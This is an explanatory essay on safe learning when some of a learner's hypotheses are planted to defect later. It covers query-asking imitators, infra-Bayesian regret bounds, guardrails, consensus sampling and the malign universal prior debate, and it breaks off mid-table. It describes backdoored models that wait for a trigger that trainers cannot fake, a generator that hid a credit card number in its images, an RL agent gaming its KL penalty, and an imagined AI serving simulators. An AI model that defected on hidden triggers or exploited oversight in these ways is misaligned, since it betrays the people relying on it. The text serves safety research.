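The argument works if the class contains the honest partner. With 50 independent facts about Sally, a class covering every combination needs about 10^15 honest hypotheses. A practical learner would generate a small selection of these, and Cohen accepted that such a learner might miss the honest partner, though a capable one could combine Ted's knowledge with Jerry's. The dispute is therefore about how the learner finds its hypotheses, which the theorems don't cover.

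### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Demski mentioned infra-Bayesianism as one way to do better without realizability. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alexander Appel, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is meant to handle non-realizability in reinforcement learning, where a learner chooses actions to earn rewards. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the environment may follow any distribution in the set and switch between them arbitrarily.

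In the machine example, "yes has probability 0.70" is false, but "yes has probability at least 0.70" is true. A learner that knows this can bet one unit on yes at even odds and expect to win at least 0.40 per print, however the machine otherwise behaves. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects it handles, but the robot has only a range of possible behaviour for the people around it, and their behaviour may change in response to what it does.

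The learner prefers the action with the best worst case over the distributions it considers possible. Its regret is the total reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the true partial hypothesis from the start, minus the total reward it received. If several partial hypotheses are true, the guarantee applies to the most favourable one.

Ordinary guarantees don't cover environments outside the class. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose hypotheses all have each observation depend only on the current action. The agent takes a low-reward action for as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1. Under every hypothesis in the class, n alternating observations have a probability of at most 1/2^n, so this habit adds almost nothing to the agent's expected regret. If the real environment does alternate, the agent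 takes the low-reward action forever.

The proved results cover fairly simple settings so far:

- Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gave bounds for a repeated choice among actions with linear structure. The total regret over T rounds grows as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The paper says that it has only scratched the surface of the subject.
- Appel and Kosoy found upper and lower bounds for general classes. The two do not meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes a learner can master with regret that grows as a power of T below 1. For tasks with a limited number of states, repeated in episodes, they reduced the growth from T^(2/3) to √T, though with an algorithm that is too slow to run on large problems.
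- Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied prediction with hypotheses that allow several answers. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes over N predictions is either constant, of order √N, or N, depending on the class.
- Kosoy and Pathak found the first fast algorithm with regret of about √T, for a special linear case. They also proved that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, which means that probably no fast algorithm exists for them.

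Kosoy and Pathak's learner does not need to fully identify the true hypothesis. In the simple version of their algorithm, it keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible and enlarges the estimate when an outcome falls outside it. If the environment never produces some of the possible outcomes, the learner does not discover that they are possible, but this does not increase its regret.

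Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It handles only small problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. When they assigned no probabilities to part of the environment's behaviour, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents.

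Partial hypotheses need only one true and useful constraint rather than an exact truth, and an honest hypothesis is much more likely to meet that requirement. A planted hypothesis can still assign a high guaranteed reward to some action, and the learner may take that action before the data refute the hypothesis. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a regret of √T over a million rounds allows 1,000 rounds with the worst possible outcome. The comparative essay also points out that neither theory has a good account of traps, which are actions that cause permanent damage.

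## Can a learner act safely before the data have removed the planted components?

A learner can avoid traps without finding them itself if someone it trusts acts for it when it is unsure. The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues asks for help when the hypotheses it gives the most weight disagree, so it can detect a defection before acting on it, even if the planted component has most of the weight. It has no separate training phase, and a demonstrator, such as a person who already does the job, stays available throughout. At each step the learner either acts or makes a query, in which case the demonstrator chooses the action.

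### How the imitator decides

The hypotheses are possible policies of the demonstrator, and the truth is the policy the demonstrator really follows. At each step the learner does the following:

1. It computes the posterior weight of every hypothesis, counting only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones. The designer fixes α in advance. The hypotheses it keeps are the top set.
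3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it.
4. It takes each action with that probability. If the top set disagrees, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the learner queries with the probability left over.

Suppose the demonstrator chooses yes with probability 0.75, as High does, and has made the first 1,000 choices. The planted component from the first example then has 67 per cent of the weight and High has 33 per cent. If α is 0.0001, the top set contains only these two. While they agree, the lowest probabilities are 0.75 for yes and 0.25 for no, and the learner acts alone. At step 1,001 the planted component gives probability 0.01 to yes and 0.99 to no. The lowest probabilities are now 0.01 for yes and 0.25 for no, so the learner queries with the remaining probability, 0.74.

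As long as the truth is in the top set, the learner by itself never picks an action with higher probability than the demonstrator would. Queries raise the action's total probability, because the demonstrator may choose it when queried. In the example, the total probability of "no" is 0.25 + 0.74 × 0.25 = 0.435, compared with 0.25 if the demonstrator acted alone. At any one step, the total is higher than the demonstrator's probability by at most a factor of 1 plus the query probability, which is never more than 2. An action that the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero.

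### What the theorems guarantee

These results assume realizability. The truth then stays in the top set at every step with probability at least

1 − α ÷ w

The truth drops out only if its posterior weight falls below α. The inverse of that weight starts at 1/w and never rises in expectation, so by the same argument as Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. In the example, w is 0.02 and the risk is at most 0.5 per cent, however much weight the planted components have.

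A second theorem limits the queries. If A is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum, over all steps, of (query probability)³ ≤ A × (24 ÷ w + 12) ÷ α³

The limit applies to the cubes of the query probabilities because the learner sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which adds a third factor of the query probability. If it saw that choice at every step, the same limit would apply to the squares. Queries have to become rarer under this limit, but their total number can still be infinite. For example, a learner that queried with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy the limit, and would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and never stop querying.

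α must be well below w to keep the truth in the top set. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the limit grows as 1/w⁴, so halving w multiplies it by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better rate is possible. The designer also has to estimate w in order to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues have no general guidance on how to do that. Starting with a run of queries helps, because the posterior weight at the end of the run can serve as the new w. In the example, 1,000 queries raise w from 0.02 to 0.33, which lowers the limit by a factor of about 67,000 if α rises in proportion.

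The main safety theorem concerns events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted the whole time. It requires that the environment and the demonstrator do not react to who chose an action. Let p be the event's probability over t steps under the demonstrator, and let S be the right-hand side of the query limit. While the truth stays in the top set, the event's probability under the imitator is, for very small p, at most about

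t² × S ÷ (ln(1 ÷ p))³

This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. In the example, S is about 2.4 × 10^15. Over 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees a risk below 1 per cent only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−62,000,000). It gives no useful limit for a one-in-a-billion event. The guarantee is much stronger for things the demonstrator would never do, since their probability stays at exactly zero.

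### A travel agency with three clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small invented task. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions about each meal, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the agent says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations become at least 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own.

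With α at 10^-14, the imitator made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs, and no client quit. About five steps in eight required no recommendation, so the imitator referred roughly 4 per cent of the real requests to the agent. It was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. For one possible answer to the second client, the policy with the most weight gave a probability of 0.22, but others in the top set gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

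The theorem comes nowhere near this performance. If all the policies have equal prior weight, the limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is

17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) × 10^42, or about 2.2 × 10^50

since there are 16 possible answers and the option of doing nothing. But 32,768 cubed probabilities can never add up to more than 32,768. Raising α to 1 per cent of w would lower the limit only to about 3 × 10^31. The experiment is also an easy case, because none of the policies in it waits and then defects.

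### When every decision needs a query

A better proof could remove only some of this looseness. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example in which any safe learner needs a number of queries proportional to 1/w.

A learner holds N equally weighted hypotheses about a demonstrator who never acts at random. One is true and the rest are planted. The learner faces N decisions. On one of them, all the planted hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action, but the learner cannot tell which decision this is. On each of the others, a different planted hypothesis recommends a wrong action and every other hypothesis recommends the right one.

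At every decision, then, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is planted on ordinary decisions and true on the one critical decision, and the learner cannot tell which case it faces without a query. A query eliminates one planted hypothesis on an ordinary decision and all the remaining ones on the critical decision. If N is 1,000 and the critical decision is equally likely to come at any point, the learner makes about 500 queries on average and 1,000 at worst. A learner that followed the majority instead would make only one wrong choice, the catastrophic one on the critical decision.

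Christiano thought that the prior weight w of a correct model of a person might be below 2^(−10^14), which would make 1/w queries impossible. Cohen accepted the example but doubted that learning would be this slow from the start. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth would probably have predicted something else, so the truth would gain weight exponentially at first. The slow phase would begin only when the remaining heavy hypotheses could all predict the demonstrator and were making deliberate errors, one at a time. By then the truth's weight would be closer to w ÷ m than to w.

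They also disagreed about whether planted hypotheses would spread out their defections. Cohen argued that a hypothesis containing a planner with its own goals has no reason to do so. Spreading out would use up the learner's queries for the benefit of other planted hypotheses, and each would do better to pick an especially important moment. Many would then pick the same moments, and one query could eliminate them together. Christiano replied that competent planners would avoid moments when a query was nearly certain. If the learner will make a billion queries and there are two billion such hypotheses, at least one of the two billion best opportunities has a query probability of at most one half. The learner should then expect to lose at least half of what the two-billionth-best opportunity is worth.

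### Kosoy's query bound

Kosoy answered Christiano's example in the same discussion with an algorithm whose queries depend mainly on m ÷ w. It needs these assumptions:

- There are two possible actions, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty.
- The designer knows a lower limit on w, discards every hypothesis lighter than that, and also knows an upper limit on m. (For simplicity, let the limits equal w and m.)
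- A learner whose hypotheses included no planted ones would act safely, whichever honest hypotheses it had.
- Making a query never turns safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour.

At each step, the learner adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. If one action leads by more than m, or has all the weight, the learner takes it. Otherwise it queries, then discards every hypothesis that predicted the wrong action.

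A learner can act safely when one action leads every other by more than m in weight. The planted components have a total weight of at most m, so the same action would lead without them, and a learner with only honest components would choose it too. Acting is also safe when all the surviving hypotheses agree on an action, because the truth is among them.

To count the queries, let P be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses. The learner queries only when the two sides differ by at most m, so the heavier side has at most (P + m) ÷ 2. The demonstrator's answer eliminates one side, and the amount by which P exceeds m therefore at least halves. After log₂(1 ÷ m) queries, P is at most 2m. From then on each query still eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight w or more, which can happen at most 2m ÷ w times. The total is at most

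log₂(1 ÷ m) + 2m ÷ w

Kosoy gave the result without the constants, as roughly log(1/m) + m/w. For a w of 2^-40, which makes 1/w about 1.1 trillion, the bound gives:

| Planted-to-true ratio | Prior weight m | Maximum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^-40 | 42 |
| 1,024 | 2^-30 | 2,078 |
| about 1 million | 2^-20 | about 2.1 million |
| about 1 billion | 2^-10 | about 2.1 billion |

The improvement over 1/w comes from assuming that mistaken hypotheses are safe to follow if they were not planted. In Christiano's example, every mistaken hypothesis is planted, so m is nearly 1 and the bound is again proportional to N. The assumption is also open to doubt because, as a comment in the discussion points out, a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

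Christiano agreed that the algorithm solved the problem for deterministic demonstrators. He expected the number of queries to grow as (m ÷ w)² for demonstrators who act partly at random, because a planted component could then do harm through small shifts in probability. Cohen was less sure that extending the result to these demonstrators would be a technicality, since probabilities that shrink to zero can still have an infinite sum. Christiano also thought m ÷ w might well be 2^100 or more, which would make either bound useless.

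A learner needs fewer queries if it can choose its own questions. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) studies a learner that identifies a deterministic program by asking what it outputs on chosen inputs. If no answer to a question has a predicted probability above one half, the answer at least doubles the truth's weight, so 40 such answers would eliminate every rival when w is 2^-40. In Christiano's example the learner does not choose which decisions it faces, and with N at 1,000 the first answer is only guaranteed to raise the truth's weight by 0.1 per cent. But choosing the questions does not solve the problem of hidden triggers. The paper proves that the learner's final answer is wrong exactly when some rival with more prior weight than the truth agrees with the truth on every question asked.

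### Could a real system work this way?

Christiano's practical worry was the compute needed to run the hypotheses. An efficient system will probably run one hypothesis most of the time, as a MAP learner does, whereas Kosoy's algorithm could multiply the compute for each prediction by about m ÷ w. Kosoy replied that a planted component that plans its defection is itself an efficient program and somehow takes account of both itself and the truth, so an efficient learner should be able to consider several hypotheses too. Christiano did not think this showed how to write such a learner. The planted program only has to consider a short list of possibilities, while the learner must search widely enough to include the truth.

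A group of networks trained from different random starting points could replace a top set. Kosoy suggested this, and also suggested training a second network to give the opposite prediction and comparing how easily the two fit the data. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. If they all have the same trigger, they will not disagree when it appears.

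Hubinger first thought that the analysis of the imitation learner avoided the problem by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained that Bayesian updating represents the training process, which may still select a harmful model. Hubinger then accepted that the result was relevant, but still expected most of the danger to come from differences between Bayesian updating and gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Kosoy regarded this as a separate gap in the theory of deep learning, since any effective learning method should approximate Bayesian learning with some rich prior. Cohen pointed out that the imitator's safety depends on error bounds, which neural networks don't have.

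Kosoy also proposed teaching a network to abstain by training it on artificial environments and rewarding it for declining to predict when the answer was ambiguous. Testing it in n environments could reduce the chance of failure in deployment to about 1/n. Hubinger replied that a model could misbehave only after seeing a sign that its trainers cannot fake, such as the factors of a published 2,048-bit number, so its trigger rate in training would be zero. Kosoy answered that a model trained only on artificial environments could not distinguish deployment from training if the real environment came from the same distribution. Hubinger doubted that anyone could build a competitive system without real data, such as internet text, and this data would let the model distinguish the two.

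Waiting for an answer can be dangerous too. Christiano asked what would happen if many AI systems stopped to ask for help at the same time. Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world, before anyone puts AI in charge of trillions of robots. That would reduce the number of systems waiting, but it would not help a car that needs an answer within a second.

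### Asking without a posterior

Later work avoids having to compute a Bayesian posterior by using other signs that a learner should not act alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses unfamiliarity. Its agent picks an action, then looks for a similar earlier situation in which the demonstrator took it. If the agent finds one, it goes ahead, and otherwise it asks for help. The method needs no prior over environments, so m ÷ w does not appear in its guarantees. A planted policy could defect without triggering a query only by choosing an action that the demonstrator had taken in a similar situation.

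The key assumption is that an action the demonstrator took in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Under this and some standard conditions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the demonstrator's and that the share of steps on which the agent makes a query falls to zero, even if some mistakes are permanent. The earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) dealt only with avoiding catastrophe.

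The number of queries over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 queries if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. An agent that needs hundreds of dimensions would query at almost every step for any realistic T.

A learner can also abstain when a few separately built models disagree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Its algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it abstains. The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the safest s models' average probability of producing one, however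 the other models behave.

With High and the planted component as the two models and s = 1, a single try at step 1,001 produces an output with probability 0.26 and abstains with probability 0.74, which is also the probability that the imitator queries. Five tries reduce the probability of abstaining to 0.22, but they raise the probability of a no to 0.75, three times its probability under High, so retrying removes much of the protection.

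Kalai and colleagues tested the method on three image generators, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a generator at random would release such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 released none for 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent with one try to zero with four. Open-ended text is harder, because even safe language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, and the algorithm then nearly always abstains. An attacker would need to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models to get a backdoor past the algorithm reliably. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds a step that excludes from the vote any models that seem unsafe for a task.

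### Why an ordinary imitator is a weak restraint

An imitator can also restrain a more capable system. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalising its KL divergence from a base policy that imitates people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restraint can fail if the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian mixture.

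For every program in the universal mixture, a planted variant copies it until some unprecedented event and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, these variants have at least 2^-Δ times the weight of the originals, and data from before the event cannot reduce that ratio. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then follow the reward-seeking policy forever while diverging from the mixture by at most Δ bits in total. If Δ is 25, that is about 17 nats over the agent's whole life, even if no person would ever act that way.

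More training data offers almost no protection. The trigger has to be an event that has not happened yet. Simple events of this kind become rarer as data accumulate, but the length of the shortest description of an event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The paper tests part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. Its total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 nats in one version and 20 in the other. A limit of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base policy would do with a probability of one in 22,000. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowed divergence early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum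 reward, and staying silent afterwards added little divergence. When another language model compared the transcripts, it preferred the unmodified Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

The agent exploited a simple behaviour that the base model had not ruled out, which supports the argument's central step. But the experiment does not test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian mixture over all programs.

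The paper's proposed remedy is to use the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. As long as the truth is in its top set, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the demonstrator. Some policies will have no permitted action at certain steps, and the agent must then ask for help. But nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. The paper suggests a group of models as a possible start, but expresses reluctance to endorse one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important hypothesis.

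### Checking actions for harm

The top set can also protect against harm when the agent is not imitating anyone. Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail, a separate check that rejects an agent's actions if they look too dangerous. Each hypothesis gives a probability that an action will cause harm, and the guardrail uses the highest one in the top set. If α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this maximum is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every step.

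Suppose an action has a 50 per cent chance of causing harm under the true hypothesis and no chance under a planted component with twice the weight. The mixture's estimate of the risk is 17 per cent, while the guardrail's is 50 per cent. A simpler version of the bound doesn't use a top set. It multiplies each hypothesis's harm probability by its posterior weight, takes the largest product and divides it by δ × w. With w at 0.02 and δ at 0.01, the result is 833, which is useless as a limit on a probability. A version for independent data avoids dividing by δ × w, but it holds only after an unknown number of observations.

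The drawback is too much caution. One hypothesis in the top set that wrongly predicts harm from an action is enough to block it, and a planted component could be designed to do this. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the mixture's average.

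The guardrail can handle one kind of planted component that data cannot remove. Suppose one hypothesis predicts harm, and another predicts only what the sensors will record as harm. The two agree as long as the sensors work, so their relative odds don't change and both can stay in the top set. If tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the initial attempt to tamper, before any data distinguish the two hypotheses.

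Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. Their design trains a network to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. The training data record most text as something a person claimed, so that the network treats people's stated goals as facts to explain. The results of using its predictions never feed back into training. A guardrail built on the predictor withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

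They prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail, under assumptions about how training proceeds and how little weight such predictors have before it begins. They argue that this weight is small because they suppose a dangerous predictor must underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards this pattern. The argument is weaker for a component that could cause a catastrophe with one wrong answer at one chosen moment. The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's own predictions, so it does not cover dangers that the data fail to reveal. Finally, the design requires that nobody has selected the training data maliciously.

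## How much prior weight would planted components have against the truth?

Kosoy's limit on queries is useful only if the ratio of planted to true weight, m ÷ w, is modest. Honest data don't change that ratio as long as the planted components make the same predictions as the truth, so its size depends mostly on the prior. Most of the debate has been about priors that favour short programs.

### Weight by program length

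A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis more weight the shorter the program that computes it. One can picture the standard rule as a game of chance in which a fair coin decides each bit of a program. A given program of L bits comes up with probability 2^-L, and this is its prior weight. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.)

A program that is k bits shorter than another therefore has 2^k times the other's weight. A 10-bit difference gives a factor of 1,024, and a 100-bit difference gives a factor of about 10^30. If the truth takes 1,000 bits and a planted component takes 990, m ÷ w is 1,024, although the lengths differ by only 1 per cent.

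The universal prior, which Solomonoff proposed in 1964, applies this rule to every program for a universal computer. As the dogmatic prior showed, program lengths depend on which universal computer one picks. Switching computers changes these lengths by at most the length of the translator that lets one computer run the other's programs. Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff Induction* that this bound leaves a lot of freedom, because for any particular sequence one can choose computers that make the difference as large as one likes. Even with translators of only 100 bits in each direction, switching computers could make the planted program 100 bits shorter and the true one 100 bits longer, which would multiply m ÷ w by 2^200.

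Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the universal prior predicts well. One can define the same family of priors without mentioning program length, and the convergence proof needs only dominance, which holds whenever the prior gives the truth positive weight. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't show that the shortest programs are not adversarial.

### A civilisation inside a short program

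Christiano (2016) argued in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* that harmful hypotheses may dominate the universal prior whenever someone uses it for an important decision. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts published between 2018 and 2025 on the argument. Xu (2020) gives the fullest exposition in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which starts with an invented programming language.

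The language is like Python, except that it ignores letters outside quotation marks unless the programmer types each of them ten times. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. Python's exec command runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and printing the same message with it takes 66. Using exec adds 44 characters however long the quoted program is, so it is the shortest way to write nearly any program. If ordinary Python has a security flaw that the new language lacks, nearly all of the shortest programs will have the flaw too.

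In the argument about the universal prior, the detour goes through a simulated civilisation:

1. Some very short programs compute whole universes. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off.
2. If such a universe is big enough and runs for long enough, intelligent beings with aims of their own may evolve in it. The program does not have to describe them.
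3. The beings discover that their laws of physics are simple. They infer that their universe is a short program in the universal prior, and that whatever the program reads out of their universe counts as a forecast in some other world.
4. They work out where people in other worlds use the universal prior for important decisions, and what those people will have observed. They write these observations wherever the program is likely to read its output.
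5. The forecasts are correct, so the component keeps its weight. When an important decision comes, the beings write something false that serves their aims.

Xu argues that a predictor that turns harmful need not be longer than one that stays honest, because the beings think of the strategy themselves and the program contains no instruction to turn harmful.

Xu estimates that a program of this kind, with its rules, starting pattern and method of reading the output, takes about 16 bytes (128 bits), within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Against this cost the beings can save some bits that an honest program has to spend. The honest program must describe our world and the place in it where the observations come from. The beings can concentrate on worlds they want to influence. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, and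 that one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring all the others saves 30 to 40 bits. If the beings otherwise use the same prior as the learner, then

planted-to-true ratio = 2^(bits saved − bits needed for the other universe)

With 40 bits saved and 128 needed, the ratio is 2^-88 and the planted component hardly matters. But the saving could be much larger. Xu also guesses that the data behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information about its circumstances. If the beings could work out one ten-thousandth of that for themselves, they would save 800 bits and the ratio would be 2^672. The argument depends on the size of this saving, which nobody knows how to measure.

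### Can the beings find the output?

Cohen's reply, *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), questions the fourth step. The universe exists in the computer's working memory, and its inhabitants cannot tell which events the program turns into output. Cohen imagines a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3^80, or about 10^38, possibilities, and a civilisation that considers them all equally likely can do no better than chance. Sensible beings would not devote many resources to such a gamble. The program would therefore need extra bits to make its inhabitants behave strangely, and these would use up the saving.

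Christiano answered by imagining our own distant future, in which people learn that their physics is a tiny program and spend a small fraction of their resources on influencing whoever might be running it. Even if only one civilisation in 100 tried this, the planted component would lose just 7 bits of prior weight. The people do not have to know how the program reads its output. They can ignore every method they cannot influence and send the same message through many of the others at once, for example in star-sized patterns of matter or in collisions at energies that never occur naturally.

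The truthful component competing with the planted ones is a program that reads one particular camera on Earth. In the underlying computation, that camera's data are an obscure pattern on a moving piece of hardware, and specifying them takes many bits. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe any rule for reading a camera that was simpler than every rule a civilisation could exploit.

### Is the detour necessary?

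Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the saving gives the beings no advantage, because a program could sample directly from whatever distribution over important worlds the beings use to choose their forecasts. That program would make the same saving without simulating a civilisation, and it would never defect. Cohen and Hutter add that the beings also have to pick out the camera's location, so they gain nothing there.

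Christiano anticipated a rival of this kind in his 2016 essay, and argued that describing the universal prior inside itself usually takes more bits than describing a simple universe in which life evolves. Cohen thought the beings would face the same overhead. If the direct program is k bits longer than the one with the civilisation, it has less prior weight by a factor of 2^k, so the dispute is again about a difference in length that nobody has calculated.

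Wyeth (2025), a former sceptic, came to accept part of the case in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The universal prior does not assume that its data come from a computer somebody is using; they could come from the inside of a star. An honest program must therefore use bits to specify a decision-maker's sensors, while beings who care only about influencing decisions get part of this information without needing extra bits. Wyeth could not tell whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify the other universe's laws.

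Wyeth told a commenter that a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of someone does not get a trillion times the prior weight of one that runs a single simulation. Picking out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain. Wyeth also says the civilisation would need to evolve early enough that its date takes few bits to specify, care about other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

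### Learners that could exist

No computer can run the universal prior. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that it never learns by always choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The blogger nostalgebraist asks, in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), how beings inside a program could then search for worlds that use this prior, since they cannot compute it either. The argument has to work when both those worlds and the beings use approximations.

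One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post proposed an approximation that limits each program's length and running time. The approximation keeps the bound on total error, but another participant objected that this bound still allows a planted component's errors to be strategically timed.

Kosoy thinks the danger extends to any powerful learner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses directly describe its own observations. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy describes a being that wizards summon to save their world and call the Holy One. The being wonders why it is the Holy One and not, say, a milkmaid. It concludes that somebody is simulating the Holy One's point of view to influence it, because this explains its position in fewer bits than the ordinary account does.

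Kosoy's remedy is to use hypotheses that describe the world without singling out the learner's viewpoint. Christiano agreed that this would remove one advantage of the planted hypotheses but doubted that it was enough. He estimated that a learner that acts only when its hypotheses agree could work if the honest hypothesis were within about 30 bits of the planted ones, a ratio of about a billion in prior weight.

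In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the universal prior is not essential to the argument. An AI that makes important decisions might think it is probably in a simulation, while the people it serves have much less reason to think they are. In Matolcsi's story, such an AI gives a planet to aliens because it hopes for a reward from its simulators. A farmer on the planet objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail just to influence the AI.

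### Is the honest program shorter?

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano and Cohen argued about m ÷ w without assuming simulated universes. Christiano considered a ratio of 2^100 or more quite possible. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, a ratio of 2^100 means the harmful version is shorter by one part in ten billion. Christiano thought it would be surprising if the two lengths were closer than that.

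Cohen's best guess was that the honest program is shorter than a planted one. A planted program has to compute the truth and also decide when and how to defect. The part that computes the truth would be an honest program by itself, and would presumably be shorter than the whole.

This is correct for programs that add a defection to the true program. Each contains the whole true program plus some bits specifying the date and the harmful act. The weights of all possible additions sum to at most 1, so these programs together weigh no more than the true program. For m ÷ w to be far above 1, some planted programs must produce the true program's predictions with shorter code.

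Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the whole. A program can run a short search and then run the program it finds. If the search finds a good model of a person, the searching program may be much shorter than that model. Cohen replied that the search without the harmful aims would then be a short honest program. For Christiano, the central question is whether the search can be separated from those aims. If it always could, the learner could just use the shortest program and would need no other protection.

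Cohen and Hutter argue along the same lines about neural networks. They consider a trained imitator that contains both a part that predicts people and a planner waiting to defect. During training, the planner only passes on the other part's predictions, which they say something inert could do. Training that favours simplicity should therefore replace the planner with something constant. But this argument assumes that the planner does not help make the predictions. In Christiano's example, the planner's search produces the model of the person, so removing the planner would make the predictions less accurate.

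Cohen's second guess, in case the first was wrong, was that the two lengths might differ by a random number of bits. If that number had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, the ratio would exceed a million only about one time in 44. Christiano's estimate instead assumes that the gap grows with the size of the model, which would make it far larger than 100 bits.

Kosoy was more optimistic about errors in the prior. Suppose the prior gives too much weight to universes with some feature, and this helps a planted hypothesis. The beings in such a universe would have evolved with the same bias, so they would mostly try to influence worlds that share the feature. If our world lacks it, their forecasts will fit our data less well. Most biases would therefore affect m and w in similar ways. Kosoy at first suggested that a very large ratio would mean we really are in a harmful simulation,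 but later withdrew this.

Christiano was not convinced, because beings in a planted hypothesis could notice mistakes in the learner's prior that its designers had missed, such as its failure to account for which decisions are important. He would prefer to build a learner that can notice these mistakes as well as any of its hypotheses can, rather than try to write down a perfect prior in advance.

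### 1,024 components with one date or many

The ratio does not determine how many queries a learner needs. Suppose the truth and each of 1,024 planted components have equal weight, so that m ÷ w is 1,024. Suppose also that every prediction is certain, each planted component defects once, and the learner queries whenever its components disagree.

| When they defect | Truth's weight after the first query | Total queries | Total queries with 2^100 components |
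|---|---|---|---|
| All at the same step | 100% | 1 | 1 |
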